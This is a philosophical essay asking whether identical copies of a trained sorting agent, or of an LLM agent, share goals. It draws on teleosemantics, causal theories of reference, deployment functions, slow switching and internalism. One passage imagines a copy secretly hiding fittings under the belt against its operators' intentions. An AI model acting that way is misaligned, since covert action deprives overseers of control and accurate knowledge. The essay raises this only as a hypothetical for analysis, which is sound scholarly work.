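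Butlin also holds that a system still has goals after its developers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from its past learning. He attributes goals to running systems rather than abstract algorithms, so the copy at Plant B would have to inherit its goal through the weights. This could happen under Millikan's theory, in which a new item can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. Here that mechanism is copying, and its purpose is to reproduce trained weights. If so, both copies in case 1 inherit the same goal, and if that goal is copper, the copy at Plant B has not achieved it.

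Moving a copy does not change its training history, but further training might change its goal. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that selection shaped for flight, but they are no longer for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection in deciding what a trait is for. On this view, if the copy at Plant B kept learning and was rewarded for collecting the alloy, its goal would come to be about the alloy, perhaps after a period when it was unclear what the goal was. If its weights are frozen, the most recent selection is still the training on copper. One proposal adds that when there is no variation left to select from, a trait keeps its function only if it is still useful. That might put the copy's goal in doubt, because a goal of collecting copper is not useful at Plant B.

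In case 2, different effects favoured the two agents' goal states, so on Papineau's account their satisfaction conditions differ. This is true whether the second team wanted the alloy or mistook it for copper, since the team rewarded its agent for collecting the alloy either way. A team that made this mistake designed its agent to collect copper, which could matter on Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics, where functions can come from design as well as from selection and learning.

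### Copper, copper-like fittings or reward

We have assumed so far, without argument, that training on copper selects for copper. But each successful attempt in training put a piece of copper in the bin, put a fitting with a certain colour and conductivity in the bin, and raised the reward. The agent's disposition persisted because of events that fit all three descriptions, so anyone using a teleosemantic theory needs a reason to prefer one.

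The agent's goal could be a fitting in the bin or the reward, because both are effects in the same chain of causes. In a biological example, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, which improved their diet and eventually their reproduction. Selection favoured the change for all these effects. Papineau proposes choosing the most immediate effect that one can attribute to the component itself. For the agent's goal state, that is plausibly a fitting in the bin rather than the reward that follows, though critics doubt that his rule always gives a single answer. Butlin's account seems to favour reward, because it defines a system as having a goal when its outputs are explained by their contribution to greater reward. If reward itself were the goal, neither copy could achieve it, since no reward arrives after training.

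Another reason to doubt that the goal is the number is that a value of 7, say, means nothing by itself. In standard decision theory, one can double every utility and add ten without changing which options are better than which. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the syntax of a language, which needs a separate account of its meaning. They suggest that rewards express a preference among ways of behaving. People can still dispute what that preference concerns. In a formal treatment they discuss, by Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives only a stream of observations, so its goals can only be about steering that stream. Goals of that kind would be the same for both agents in case 2, because their observations match.

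*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a related idea, the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal consistent with the rewards in training. For simplicity, it assumes that training picks one of these goals at random. Some goals in such a set lead to different behaviour in new conditions, and experiments on goal misgeneralisation can detect those differences. Such experiments could not show whether an agent with only these two sensors wants copper or copper-like fittings, because it would collect the alloy in either case.

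It is harder to choose between copper and copper-like fittings than between either of them and reward, because every fitting in training that matched one description also matched the other. Jerry Fodor raised this problem using the example of a frog. Suppose that in its pond all the flies, and only the flies, are small, dark and moving. Then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the frog's evolutionary history does not seem to determine which of the two its signal represents.

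Karen Neander's solution is to ask what the system can respond to. A frog's eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so they cannot have been selected for detecting nutrition. The sorting agent's sensors likewise respond to colour and conductivity but not to atomic structure. Neander also rules out the pattern of light on the sensor as the content, because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. On her theory, the agent's belief-like state is about fittings of a certain colour and conductivity, so it is correct at both plants. But she offers this as a theory of perception, so it does not settle what the agent's goal is.

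Paul Pietroski's story of the kimus shows why the choice between her approach and Millikan's matters. Kimus are imaginary creatures that acquire, by mutation, a liking for the sight of red. Each morning it draws them up the nearest hill. Selection favours the mutation solely because this keeps them away from predators called snorfs, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the relevant state represents a space free of snorfs. Pietroski finds this absurd, since a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would happily join a crowd of them around a red flag. A defender of Millikan can reply that walking up to the flag shows only that kimus are easy to fool. The copy at Plant B is in much the same position, and its readiness to collect the alloy is equally poor evidence about what it wants.

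Other proposals favour copper more directly. Manolo Martínez argues that the content is the natural kind that explains why the useful properties occur together. In training, the right colour went with the right conductivity because the items were copper. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* combines this idea with Millikan's, on the grounds that Millikan's narrows the problem without fully solving it and Martínez's has significant drawbacks. Fred Dretske once suggested that a creature represents a distant thing, rather than the signs of it, only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. The sorting agent as described does not meet this condition, but an agent that learned to use a new density sensor because density also helped it find copper would come closer.

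If an agent's goal depends on the property that explains why its behaviour persisted, then the way the reward works also matters. Suppose a chemist tested every fitting and the agent earned reward only for copper. A lookalike would have earned nothing, so the fittings being copper explains the reward. If a program instead calculated the reward from the agent's own camera and probe, colour and conductivity explain the reward, and being copper is irrelevant. By this reasoning, two training runs on the same copper could produce the same weights but different goals, which is odd but not absurd. The reasoning also gives developers who want a goal to concern copper a reason to base the reward on a test for copper.

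Some philosophers accept that there may be no single answer. Daniel Dennett thinks that indeterminacy of this sort is harmless, and Bergman compares the frog's case to vagueness. For the comparison between copies, it is often possible to do without an answer:

| If the goal is... | Case 1 (one training) | Case 2 (copper at one plant, alloy at the other) |
|---|---|---|
| copper in the bin | Same goal, and the copy at Plant B fails | Different goals, and both agents succeed |
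| fittings with copper's colour and conductivity in the bin | Same goal, and both copies succeed | Same goal, and both agents succeed |
| a high reward | Same goal, and neither copy achieves it after training | Same goal, and neither agent achieves it after training |

The verdict on case 1 is the same in every row, so anyone who accepts that training history fixes goals can conclude that the copies share a goal, even without knowing what it is. This holds even if the goal is indeterminate, because it is indeterminate in the same way for both copies. The verdict on case 2 depends on the first row. I think the proposals of Millikan and Martínez make that row defensible if the reward depended on the metal, but much less defensible if it depended on the sensors.

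### Goals that come from words

Many agents get their tasks in English and have read about copper but never had a sensor near it. Training may still give their internal states content. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that LLM training is the kind of selection process that teleosemantics requires, though they leave open whether LLMs have beliefs and desires. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) proposes that fine-tuning on people's preferences gives internal states functions that involve the world, and that predicting text alone may do so in limited domains. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a more modest conclusion about one early type of language system. He applies Millikan's theory to the lists of numbers that stand for words in the system and concludes that they describe the contexts in which words appear. A state of that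 kind would be about the word "copper" and the words that appear near it, not about the metal.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could then read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. If a club played Othello with the two colours swapped throughout, its lists of moves would be identical, and so would a model trained on them from the same starting weights and random numbers. This is an example of case 2 that doesn't depend on lucky sensor readings. Either the matching states represent black in one model and white in the other, or they represent something common to both, such as the pieces of whoever moved first.

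Causal-chain theories give another account of how history connects words with things. On Saul Kripke's account, someone first names a thing, and later speakers who get the name through a chain of earlier uses refer to that thing, even if they know nothing true about it. Cappelen and Dever defended externalism about AI on related grounds in 2021, but they thought existing theories had "crippling anthropocentric biases", because those theories describe how people name things and pass the names on. They proposed removing what is peculiar to humans and keeping the general pattern, in which something anchors a term to the world and later uses inherit the connection. That pattern would apply even to the sorting agent, which uses no words. The copper in its training would be the anchor, and both copies in case 1 would inherit the connection to copper.

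Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that standard theories of reference may already be enough to account for language models' words. In one of their examples, ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail does not refer to Peano. Luke, a student who knows nothing about Peano except that sentence, which he read in a short article, sends it to a friend. His message is false, since Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about Peano, because a history of use connects Luke's words to the man. A language model trained on the same article has at least the beginnings of such a history, because its input consists of words that people used to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim that this settles the matter, since it remains open whether a model belongs to a community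 of speakers in the right way.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, is more confident. He assumes that LLMs have no mental states like ours, but argues that their words still refer to the same things as ours because training preserves the reference the words had in the training text. He argues this first for names and then for "paradigm terms", which are roughly words like "water" whose reference depends on sample cases.

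Two replies from 2025 reject this optimism. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, notes that Kripke himself required a person who learns a name to intend to use it for what the previous speaker referred to, and argues that history without intentions cannot determine what a word refers to. The history of "water" on Earth can explain why the word does not refer to XYZ, because that history includes H2O and not XYZ. But it cannot explain why the word does not refer to oxygen, because every event in it that involved H2O also involved oxygen. Appealing to chemists, who reserve the word for pure samples of H2O, does not help much, because what they call "water" varies with the experiment.

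The frog's problem also arises for a causal theory of words. The history that links the word "copper" to copper also links it to metal, to pipes and to things with a reddish shine. Ostertag's concession is still useful for comparing copies, because history can separate copper from the alloy, which is necessary for finding a difference in case 2. But finding that difference also requires some other reason to think that the word, or the goal, picks out a particular metal and not metal in general.

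Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than Ostertag. They argue that when Sita says a bat is stuck in the window, only her intention determines whether she means an animal or sports equipment. The same applies to pronouns, words like "tall" and ultimately every expression, since any string of letters could have meant something else. They conclude that LLM outputs have no meaning because LLMs lack the necessary intentions. The argument is strong against the idea that strings have meaning by themselves. It is weaker in claiming that LLMs lack the necessary intentions, because that depends on a theory of intention. A teleosemanticist could reply that training may give a model states that function as intentions. Evidence that a model settles on one sense of "bat" before it writes the next sentence would support that reply.

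Suppose each plant runs an LLM agent with the instruction "Fill the bin with copper fittings". If Koch is right, "copper" in the model's text refers to copper at both plants, because the people who wrote its training data were talking about copper. Luke's word is similarly about Peano even though he could not tell Peano from Gödel. A goal that the model adopts through the word "copper" would also concern copper, so the agent at Plant B would have failed. "Copper-like fittings" is a serious candidate for the goal of an agent trained only by reward, but a much weaker one here, because English has a separate phrase for things that merely look like copper and the instruction did not use it.

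However, a model can use a word that refers to something without having a goal about that thing. For example, it can write "I want copper" as a line in a play. The word fixes the content of a goal only if it is connected to some state that steers the model's actions. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, discuss what words refer to and set aside what the model itself refers to.

If the sceptics are right, the instruction still has a meaning, because a person wrote it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant in passing that an output may get its meaning from a user's prompt. The two copies could then share a goal taken from the instruction. This is less clear if the staff at Plant B also use "copper" for the alloy, as the doctors in Burge's second community used "arthritis" for more than arthritis. The word in the training data then traces back to copper, while the word in the prompt traces back to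 a wider class of metals. Causal-chain theories, as they stand, do not determine which use the copy's word continues.

### A duplicate without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Friends and family would notice no difference. But neither selection nor learning shaped any part of Swampman, so on standard teleosemantic theories, which make content depend on such a history, he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this very hard to accept.

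The equivalent for the sorting agent is a file of random numbers that happens to match its weights. Even for a network of only 1,000 16-bit weights, the probability of a match is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸¹⁶. A machine at Plant A running this file would fill a bin with copper exactly as it does with the trained weights. On the standard theories, only the system with the trained weights would have a goal.

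The agents at both plants are ordinary copies, made from a trained original, whereas Davidson's story requires that Swampman was not copied from him. The random file would also be a different case if engineers had generated many such files and kept the one that sorted copper best, because that would have been a form of selection.

Butlin accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent. He also discusses a less fanciful case that I find more troubling for his view. If developers know what a reinforcement learning agent does in every situation, they can use supervised learning to train another system to do the same. Butlin denies that this mimic is an agent, because its training did not depend on the consequences of its actions. But the two systems would behave alike, so someone responsible for safety at the plant would have as much reason to watch one as the other.

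Defenders of teleosemantics have several replies to Swampman. Millikan and Neander say that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs and desires is wrong, much as it was wrong to think there could be water without H2O. Papineau says that his theory describes what beliefs and desires are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature cannot refute it. Peter Schulte objects that if beliefs and desires consist in what the theory describes, no possible creature could have them without it. Others give up the appeal to history. On Bence Nanay's account, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Applying this account to a machine would require a substitute for fitness, and the choice of substitute would largely determine the machine's goal.

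The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski uses a version of teleosemantics in which the meaning of something is what it has been optimised to reflect. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski (2025) responds to an objection about Swampman from a reader, James Diacoumis, by separating two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process in its past shaped it for a purpose. It is structurally optimised if assuming a purpose is a good way to predict its features, whatever their origin. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense. A patch of gas whose particles briefly drift into the shape "1+1=2" is also structurally optimised, so anyone who uses this sense to attribute thoughts to Swampman has to accept that the gas means something too. Diacoumis replied that one could require a working system that produces and uses representations, which Swampman has and the gas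 lacks. Demski regards the choice between the two senses as largely open.

The choice matters more for copies than for gas. The agents in case 2 have the same structure, so under structural optimisation their pasts cannot give them different goals. Any difference would have to come from what best predicts each agent's behaviour in its current environment. Under the historical sense, the verdicts on both cases stand, but the random file has no goal.

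Demski also suggests, as a compromise, that Swampman's thoughts might mean nothing when he first appears and acquire meaning as his brain adjusts them to what he sees. A copy with frozen weights and no memory could not make lasting adjustments of this kind. A copy that keeps notes on the fittings it handles perhaps could, and at Plant B those notes would be about the alloy.

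## Judging the copies by their present surroundings and use

Some philosophers tie what a state is about to present facts, such as what now causes it or what people now use the system for. Their theories can imply that the two copies of the sorting agent in case 1 have different goals because they are installed at different plants. Theories based on training history alone rule this out, because they imply that ten years of handling the alloy at Plant B would make no difference to the copy's goal. These philosophers wrote about animals, people and chatbots, not copied sorting machines, so anyone judging the two plants has to work out what each theory implies.

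### What now causes a state

A ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of growth because a year's growth normally causes a ring. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys attempts to explain in a similar way what thoughts are about. In the simplest, a covariation theory, a mental state is about whatever reliably causes it.

The sorting agent enters a state, *S*, when its camera and probe detect a suitable fitting. Copper causes *S* at Plant A, and the alloy causes it at Plant B. If *S* represents its usual local cause, it represents copper in one copy and the alloy in the other. This reasoning does not apply directly to the goal state, because a full bin does not cause the state that makes the arm fill it. But if the goal is a bin full of whatever *S* represents, the copies' goals also differ.

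This verdict depends heavily on the word "local". The alloy would cause *S* at Plant A if someone delivered it there, and copper would cause *S* at Plant B. If a state is about everything that would cause it, then in both copies *S* is about copper, the alloy and anything else that gives the same readings.

Counting every cause also makes mistakes impossible. A fox in poor light may put someone in the state that dogs usually cause. We would normally say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but if every cause counts, the state is about dogs or foxes and is therefore correct. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Restricting the theory to local causes does not solve it. If a crate of the alloy reaches Plant A by mistake, the alloy becomes a local cause there too, so the theory still implies that the copy makes no error in picking it up.

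Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start this line of work, proposed counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. This rules out a smudged lens but includes the alloy at Plant B, which is normal there. Fodor objected that a state could then mean different things in different conditions, with no neutral way to choose between them. Someone who thinks the two copies differ might accept that, since they already believe the state means different things at the two plants. But then they cannot call the alloy at Plant B an error, even if the supplier has been sending it by mistake for a year.

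Stampe also considered a photograph of Judy, whose identical twin is Trudy. The photograph resembles both women equally, but it is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. It would still be of Judy if someone hung it in Trudy's house, whereas a camera taken there would take pictures of Trudy. Trained weights are like the photograph because copper helped to form them, but they are also like the camera because they produce a new *S* for each new fitting. Much of the disagreement about case 1 is over which comparison is better.

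Fred Dretske tried to explain error by appealing to learning. He held that a state acquires its content while a teacher is training the learner to respond to dogs, so if a fox later causes that state, the learner has made a mistake. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning stops. This objection is weak against a system with frozen weights, because its developers can name the last training step. Fodor's second objection is harder to answer. A fox would also have caused the state on the last day of training, so the learner may have learned to detect dogs or foxes all along. Dretske can't reply that the teacher meant dogs, because he wanted to explain content without assuming that anyone's thoughts already had it. Whether or not his proposal can meet this objection, it makes content depend on history again, and so gives both copies in case 1 the same goal.

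Fodor's own theory does not rely on history. Foxes cause the dog state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. Fodor held that a state is about the cause that its other causes depend on in this one-sided way at a single time. This theory does not determine whether *S* is about copper or the alloy, because any change in the agent that stopped either one from causing *S* would also stop the other. The same problem arises for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade.

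The sorting agent has a one-sided dependence, but it favours the sensor readings. If copper changed colour, it would no longer cause *S*, though the old combination of readings still would. If that combination stopped causing *S*, copper would stop too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for a person who detects dogs through a single sensory pattern, but calls that assumption unrealistic because people can recognise dogs by many sights and sounds. The assumption is nearly true of an agent with one camera and one probe. Applied literally, Fodor's theory implies that both copies want certain readings and that neither wants a metal. A theory of this kind has to exclude the fox without making the state about a pattern on the sensor. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call doing both "the hard problem" for causal theories that use only probabilities.

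### What people use the system for

The height of mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, so people can use the same tube as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. Which quantity it measures depends on how they use it. A trained network's goals might also depend on its use, in which case identical copies used differently could have different goals.

The philosopher Iwan Williams makes a proposal of this kind in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk in the programme of ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference. "Etiological" functions come from a thing's causal history, such as its training. Williams keeps the idea that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, but he derives that function from people's intentions. An AI system has what he calls a deployment function to do X if people design,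 deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

That definition covers whole systems, whereas *S* is a state inside one. Engineers usually give the parts of a machine their functions by planning what each part will do, but nobody plans the parts of a trained network. The philosopher Hurshman concluded in 2024 that such parts have no functions derived from intentions. Williams replies that intentions can give parts functions indirectly. If a system's function is to do G, and a component contributes to G by doing F, then the component's function is to do F. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would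 survive the sea, so the minerals' function was to form the plates.

He sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI:

- A function must be a standard that a component can fail to meet. This excludes the weaker idea that a part's function is whatever role it happens to play.
- The account must allow misrepresentation. A component that is supposed to carry information about copper, and fails to, misrepresents.
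- It must suit the explanations that researchers give when they study the insides of AI models. They usually want to know how a component helps with the tasks that people now use the model for, so that they can predict failures and fix them.

Williams thinks functions from training meet the first two requirements, but only deployment functions meet all three. The case for the third requirement is weaker than it looks. Every fitting of that colour in the agent's training was copper, which explains why it accepts the alloy at least as well as anything about its present job does.

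On this proposal, the function of *S* depends more on people's purposes than on the metal on the belt. If the staff at Plant B know they stock an alloy and use the copy to collect it, *S* has the function of indicating the alloy, so the copies have different functions even though they share all their training. If the staff believe they stock copper and want copper, *S* has the same function at both plants, and it misrepresents the fittings at Plant B. Unlike a covariation theory, this account can therefore count mistaking the alloy for copper as an error at a plant that has never stocked anything else. It also gives a purpose to the file of random numbers that happens to match the agent's weights, if someone uses it.

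It is less clear that a deployment function is a goal, since a corkscrew has the function of opening bottles but has no goals. The difference matters most when an agent does something that nobody intended. Suppose the copy at Plant B starts hiding fittings under the belt. No one designed or deployed it to do that, or uses it for that purpose, so a state that steers the hiding contributes to no deployment function and, by the definition, gets no content from one. Yet a safety engineer would want to interpret that state most. A defender of the definition could reply that *S* still has content from its role in sorting, and that the hiding uses *S*. This would explain which things the copy hides, but not what counts as success for the state that makes it hide them.

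Another doubt is whether the goal would belong to the copy or to the staff. The sign "%" means percent because people use it that way, and philosophers call such meaning derived. Most causal theories are meant to explain underived meaning, which human thoughts seem to have without anyone's agreement. A goal that depends on the staff's intentions would also be derived, so some will conclude that it belongs to the staff and that the copy merely serves it.

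### Designers, operators and users

The people who "design, deploy or use" a system may want different things. If the designers' intentions take priority, copies of one system will normally have the same function everywhere. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses the term "techno-function" for a system's technical capabilities as its designers intended them. The standard form of a techno-function is to predict, recognise or generate one thing using another. The sorting agent's techno-function might be to recognise copper fittings using colour and conductivity, and moving a copy to Plant B would not change what its designers intended.

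*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* applies a similar idea to language. It rejects Koch's view that a language model's names refer because training continues the chain of use that began with human speakers. It argues that training uses people's sentences only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The article claims instead that the model's words refer because its designers intended to build something that gives true answers in our language, and succeeded. The model needs no intentions of its own, just as a thermostat needs none to display the correct temperature. The article's evidence about how training works comes partly from ChatGPT's own description, which is a weak source. But its claim about the designers' intentions could be right even if Koch is right about the chain.

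The article's main argument implies that when an LLM agent is instructed to collect copper, "copper" has the same reference at both plants, since the designers are the same. One of the article's examples suggests otherwise. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive automated messages from their bank addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of the two men, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either when the program sent it. The reference depends partly on the programmers' general intentions and partly on which man filled in the form. So one program can use the same word for different people because its customers meant different people. Similarly, if the manager at Plant B wrote "copper" on an installation form and meant the alloy, the agent's word "copper" could refer to the alloy there.

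Suppose the developers designed the agent to collect copper, the manager at Plant B deployed it to clear the belt, and a night-shift worker uses it to gather metal that will conduct well enough for a repair. On Williams's definition as it stands, the copy has all three functions. When the alloy drops into the bin, the copy fails at the first and succeeds at the other two. These functions do not give the copy a single goal to compare with the goal of its counterpart at Plant A, though they may accurately describe a tool, much as a chair can be for sitting on and, today, for propping a door open. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme that includes Williams, lists the role of user and designer intentions among its open questions.

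Every rule for deciding whose intention takes priority has awkward results. If the current user's intention decides, the copy's goal changes when the night shift begins, though nothing has changed in the machine or on the belt. If the designer's intention decides, a customer who openly buys the agent to collect the alloy has bought a machine that fails by the designer's standard whenever it does what he wants. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes systems that act on their user's intent, systems that pursue their own goals, and systems whose intent belongs to the system and user together. Human intentions could fix the goal directly only in the first case, and perhaps partly in the third. The paper also notes that a system usually has to decide details its user left open. A manager who says "fill the bin with those" may never have considered what metal the fittings are made of.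 In that case, the manager's intention doesn't settle whether the goal is copper or copper-like fittings, any more than the training did.

### A traveller who stays

In case 4, a copy has worked with copper for some time before its operators switch it to the alloy. Philosophers call the human equivalent slow switching. Burge introduced it in 1988, and Paul Boghossian developed it a year later. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), secret agents move Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he carries on with his life without noticing. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O. Many externalists say it comes to refer to XYZ as he gets used to applying it to XYZ and talking to the locals about it.

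Externalists disagree about how quickly the content of thoughts changes after a move. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens hold that our current surroundings always determine what our thoughts are about. On their view, the copy's goal would change as soon as the operators connected it to the arm at Plant B. Burge holds that content depends on how a person is committed to things, and that it usually would not change right after a move.

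The example raises a worry about externalism. Oscar cannot tell by reflection whether his thoughts are about H2O or XYZ, so it may seem that he does not know what he is thinking. Burge answered that a person who judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" cannot be wrong, because making the judgement involves having the thought. Boghossian objected that such judgements do not amount to knowledge. If Oscar forgets nothing, he should still know later whatever he knew before the move. But later he cannot say whether his earlier thoughts were about H2O or XYZ, so apparently he never knew. If a copy could make judgements of Burge's kind about its goal, its reports could not be wrong either, but they would not show whether its goal had changed. "My goal is to collect copper" would be true before and after a switch, because the meaning of "copper" would have changed along with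 the goal.

Switches of this kind can also happen on Earth. Peter Ludlow pointed out in 1995 that "chicory" and "endive" swap meanings between American and British English, so an American who settles in London may gradually come to mean a different salad leaf by each word. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* reports that some philosophers consider such cases fairly common. They are probably more common for AI agents than for people, because a company can move an ordering agent from its American restaurants to its British ones in seconds.

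Philosophers also disagree about how a switch changes a person's concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* lists several possibilities: Oscar's old concept may give way to a new one, he may have both, he may have a single concept that covers both liquids, or there may be no fact about which he has. If he has both, he could use "water" for H2O when he recalls his childhood and for XYZ when he orders a drink. Jane Heal, one of the few philosophers to examine how a switch happens, starts from Putnam's idea that people use certain samples as standards and apply a word to whatever is like them. On her account, a switch occurs when samples the person remembers from the new place become the standards. In the first few days after the move, someone explaining "water" would mention both last week's bath and the glass on the table, and Heal asks when the change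 would be complete.

### Frozen weights, stored notes and continued learning

A copy with frozen weights and no memory keeps no samples from earlier fittings, so it responds to the ten-thousandth alloy fitting as it did to the first. On Heal's account, it can never complete a switch, so its goal would still concern whatever it concerned before the move.

An externalist could reply that the agent's circumstances change even if the agent does not. Perhaps the content of *S* is determined by whatever has caused it most often over the agent's whole history. Suppose the agent handled 100,000 copper fittings before the move and handles 2,000 alloy fittings a day after it. The alloy would become the more common cause on the fifty-first day, and the copy's goal would change that day even though nothing inside the machine had changed and nothing unusual had happened around it. The rule is consistent,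 but it is hard to see why that day should matter. The experiment with settlers on Twin Earth doesn't help much here. The settlers who lived normally both used the liquid and remembered it, and those who slept did neither, so the experiment has no group like the frozen copy, which uses the alloy every day and remembers none of it.

Stored notes can provide what the frozen weights lack. Suppose the agent keeps the readings from its latest 1,000 fittings and accepts a new fitting only if it is similar enough to those. The stored readings then act as samples in Heal's sense. For half a day after the move, the store contains both copper and alloy readings, and then only alloy readings. Her question about completion would therefore have a precise answer, which it rarely has for people. An engineer could also easily undo the switch by restoring the old file. A log that the agent writes but never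 consults would not have this effect, because the agent would not use it as a standard.

Some equipment gives a reason not to judge a copy by its present surroundings. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an artefact's mechanisms for correcting itself can show what it is supposed to track, and so what counts as being broken or fooled. If the agent checked its probe every morning against a piece of copper bolted to its frame, there would be some reason to say that it was still looking for copper at Plant B and that the alloy was fooling it. If it instead recalibrated itself against the fittings on the belt, its standard would change when the fittings did. The agent could have the same frozen weights in both cases.

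A copy that keeps learning seems closest to Oscar, but with a perfect lookalike its learning may change nothing. In the earlier reward-learning example, the agent's estimates approached 0.9 for gripping a fitting and 1 for dropping it in the bin. If the staff at Plant B give a reward of 1 for each alloy fitting in the bin, the error for gripping is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the error for dropping is 1 − 1 = 0. The agent makes no corrections, so its weights stay the same as a frozen copy's.

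The two copies would still respond differently if the rewards stopped. The learning copy's estimate for dropping a fitting in the bin would fall from 1 to 0.5 after one attempt, and in time it would stop collecting, while the frozen copy would carry on. So the learning copy's behaviour now depends on what happens when it collects the alloy, and the frozen copy's depends only on what happened with copper. This gives a reason to attribute a new goal to the learning copy alone, even though nobody could tell the two apart by inspecting their weights. Someone who cares about selection by training could also accept this reason.

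For an LLM agent, conversation could partly substitute for learning. Richardson's *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* describes the person in Burge's example as someone whose concepts shift to match those of a new linguistic community. If the staff at Plant B call the alloy "copper" in every message, a long conversation gives the agent such a community. But a new conversation starts without it unless the operators save the messages or put the local usage in the system prompt.

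Sanford Goldberg's guidelines for interpreting Oscar suggest how to treat such an agent. By default, an interpreter should take Oscar's words to fit his present surroundings. The default does not apply if he has only just arrived, and it may not apply if he means to report a particular event from before the move or if his reasons make sense only in relation to the old place. In the last two cases, Goldberg gives weight to whether Oscar would reject the local interpretation if told about the switch. Unlike the sorting agent, an LLM agent can understand such news. If it learned that the fittings were an alloy and replied that it had been asked for copper and would stop, that would count against the claim that its goal had switched. A single reply would be weak evidence, since it might change with the wording of the prompt.

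## Judging the copies by internal state alone

Internalists hold that a system's goals don't depend on its training history or present use, because both lie outside the running copy. They conclude that strict duplicates have the same goals wherever they are and however they came to exist. By this view, the copies at Plant A and Plant B have the same goals, and so do the separately trained agents in case 2 and the machine running a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights.

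Many people find it natural to judge the copies by internal state alone. Brook points out in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that the contents of our thoughts seem to stay with us whatever surroundings we are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an argument by Gabriel Segal that starts from concepts such as that of a ghost, which refer to nothing in the world. People still reason with these concepts and act on them. If a wish to appease a ghost can affect what someone does even though there are no ghosts, perhaps a wish for water does not get its content from H2O either.

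### The same movements for the same reasons

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument for this kind of view in 1987. Desires explain behaviour through their content. For example, someone turns on the tap because she wants water. Fodor held that sciences classify things by their causal powers, meaning what they would cause in any circumstances the laws of nature allow. Physical duplicates would cause the same things in the same circumstances, so a science of behaviour should classify them together. The content it uses must therefore be narrow, meaning that physical duplicates share it.

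The argument fits the two plants well. The metal can affect the arm only through the sensor readings, which are the same in both plants. Any explanation of how the processing makes one arm close on a fitting is therefore equally true of the other arm.

*Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan, 1991) describes a comparison Fodor used, in which every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle while a certain coin lies heads up and as a T-particle while it lies tails up. Turning the coin over changes every particle's class but not how any particle behaves. A physics with these two classes would be pointless, and Fodor thought the same of a psychology that separated duplicates according to the liquid around them.

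One objection is that the duplicates do behave differently, since one arm collects copper and the other collects the alloy. Fodor answered that this reasoning absurdly implies that human duplicates must have different brain states. Egan rejects his answer with the example of a company that builds two identical answering machines. One, for single people, says "I love you", and the other, for the Isle of View Hotel, makes the same sounds to say "Isle of View". A linguist would count two messages and an engineer would count two machines of one type, and both would be right. So the arms may be doing different things even though the copies are internally the same. But this doesn't show that the copies have different goals, because the difference between the belts is enough to explain why the bins fill with different metals.

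*Content and Context* (Baker, 1994) examines a stricter test that Fodor proposed in 1991. Under this test, a difference in content is a difference in causal powers only if its connection with its effects is not true by definition. If thinking about topology gave people headaches, that connection would pass the test, because people would have to discover it. The difference between wanting water and wanting XYZ fails, because it is true by definition that people who want water drill for water and people who want XYZ drill for XYZ.

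Baker replies with a story about two physical duplicates on identical quiz shows. In the first contestant's community, as in ours, "jade" covers both jadeite and nephrite, while in the second's it covers only jadeite. Each host holds up a piece of nephrite, and each contestant says, "The stone is jade." The first wins the grand prize and the second wins nothing. It isn't true by definition that a belief about jade produces a winning answer, so the difference in content passes Fodor's test. The story works against the test, but a defender of Fodor could say that the local meaning of "jade" explains who wins, without any difference in what the contestants believe.

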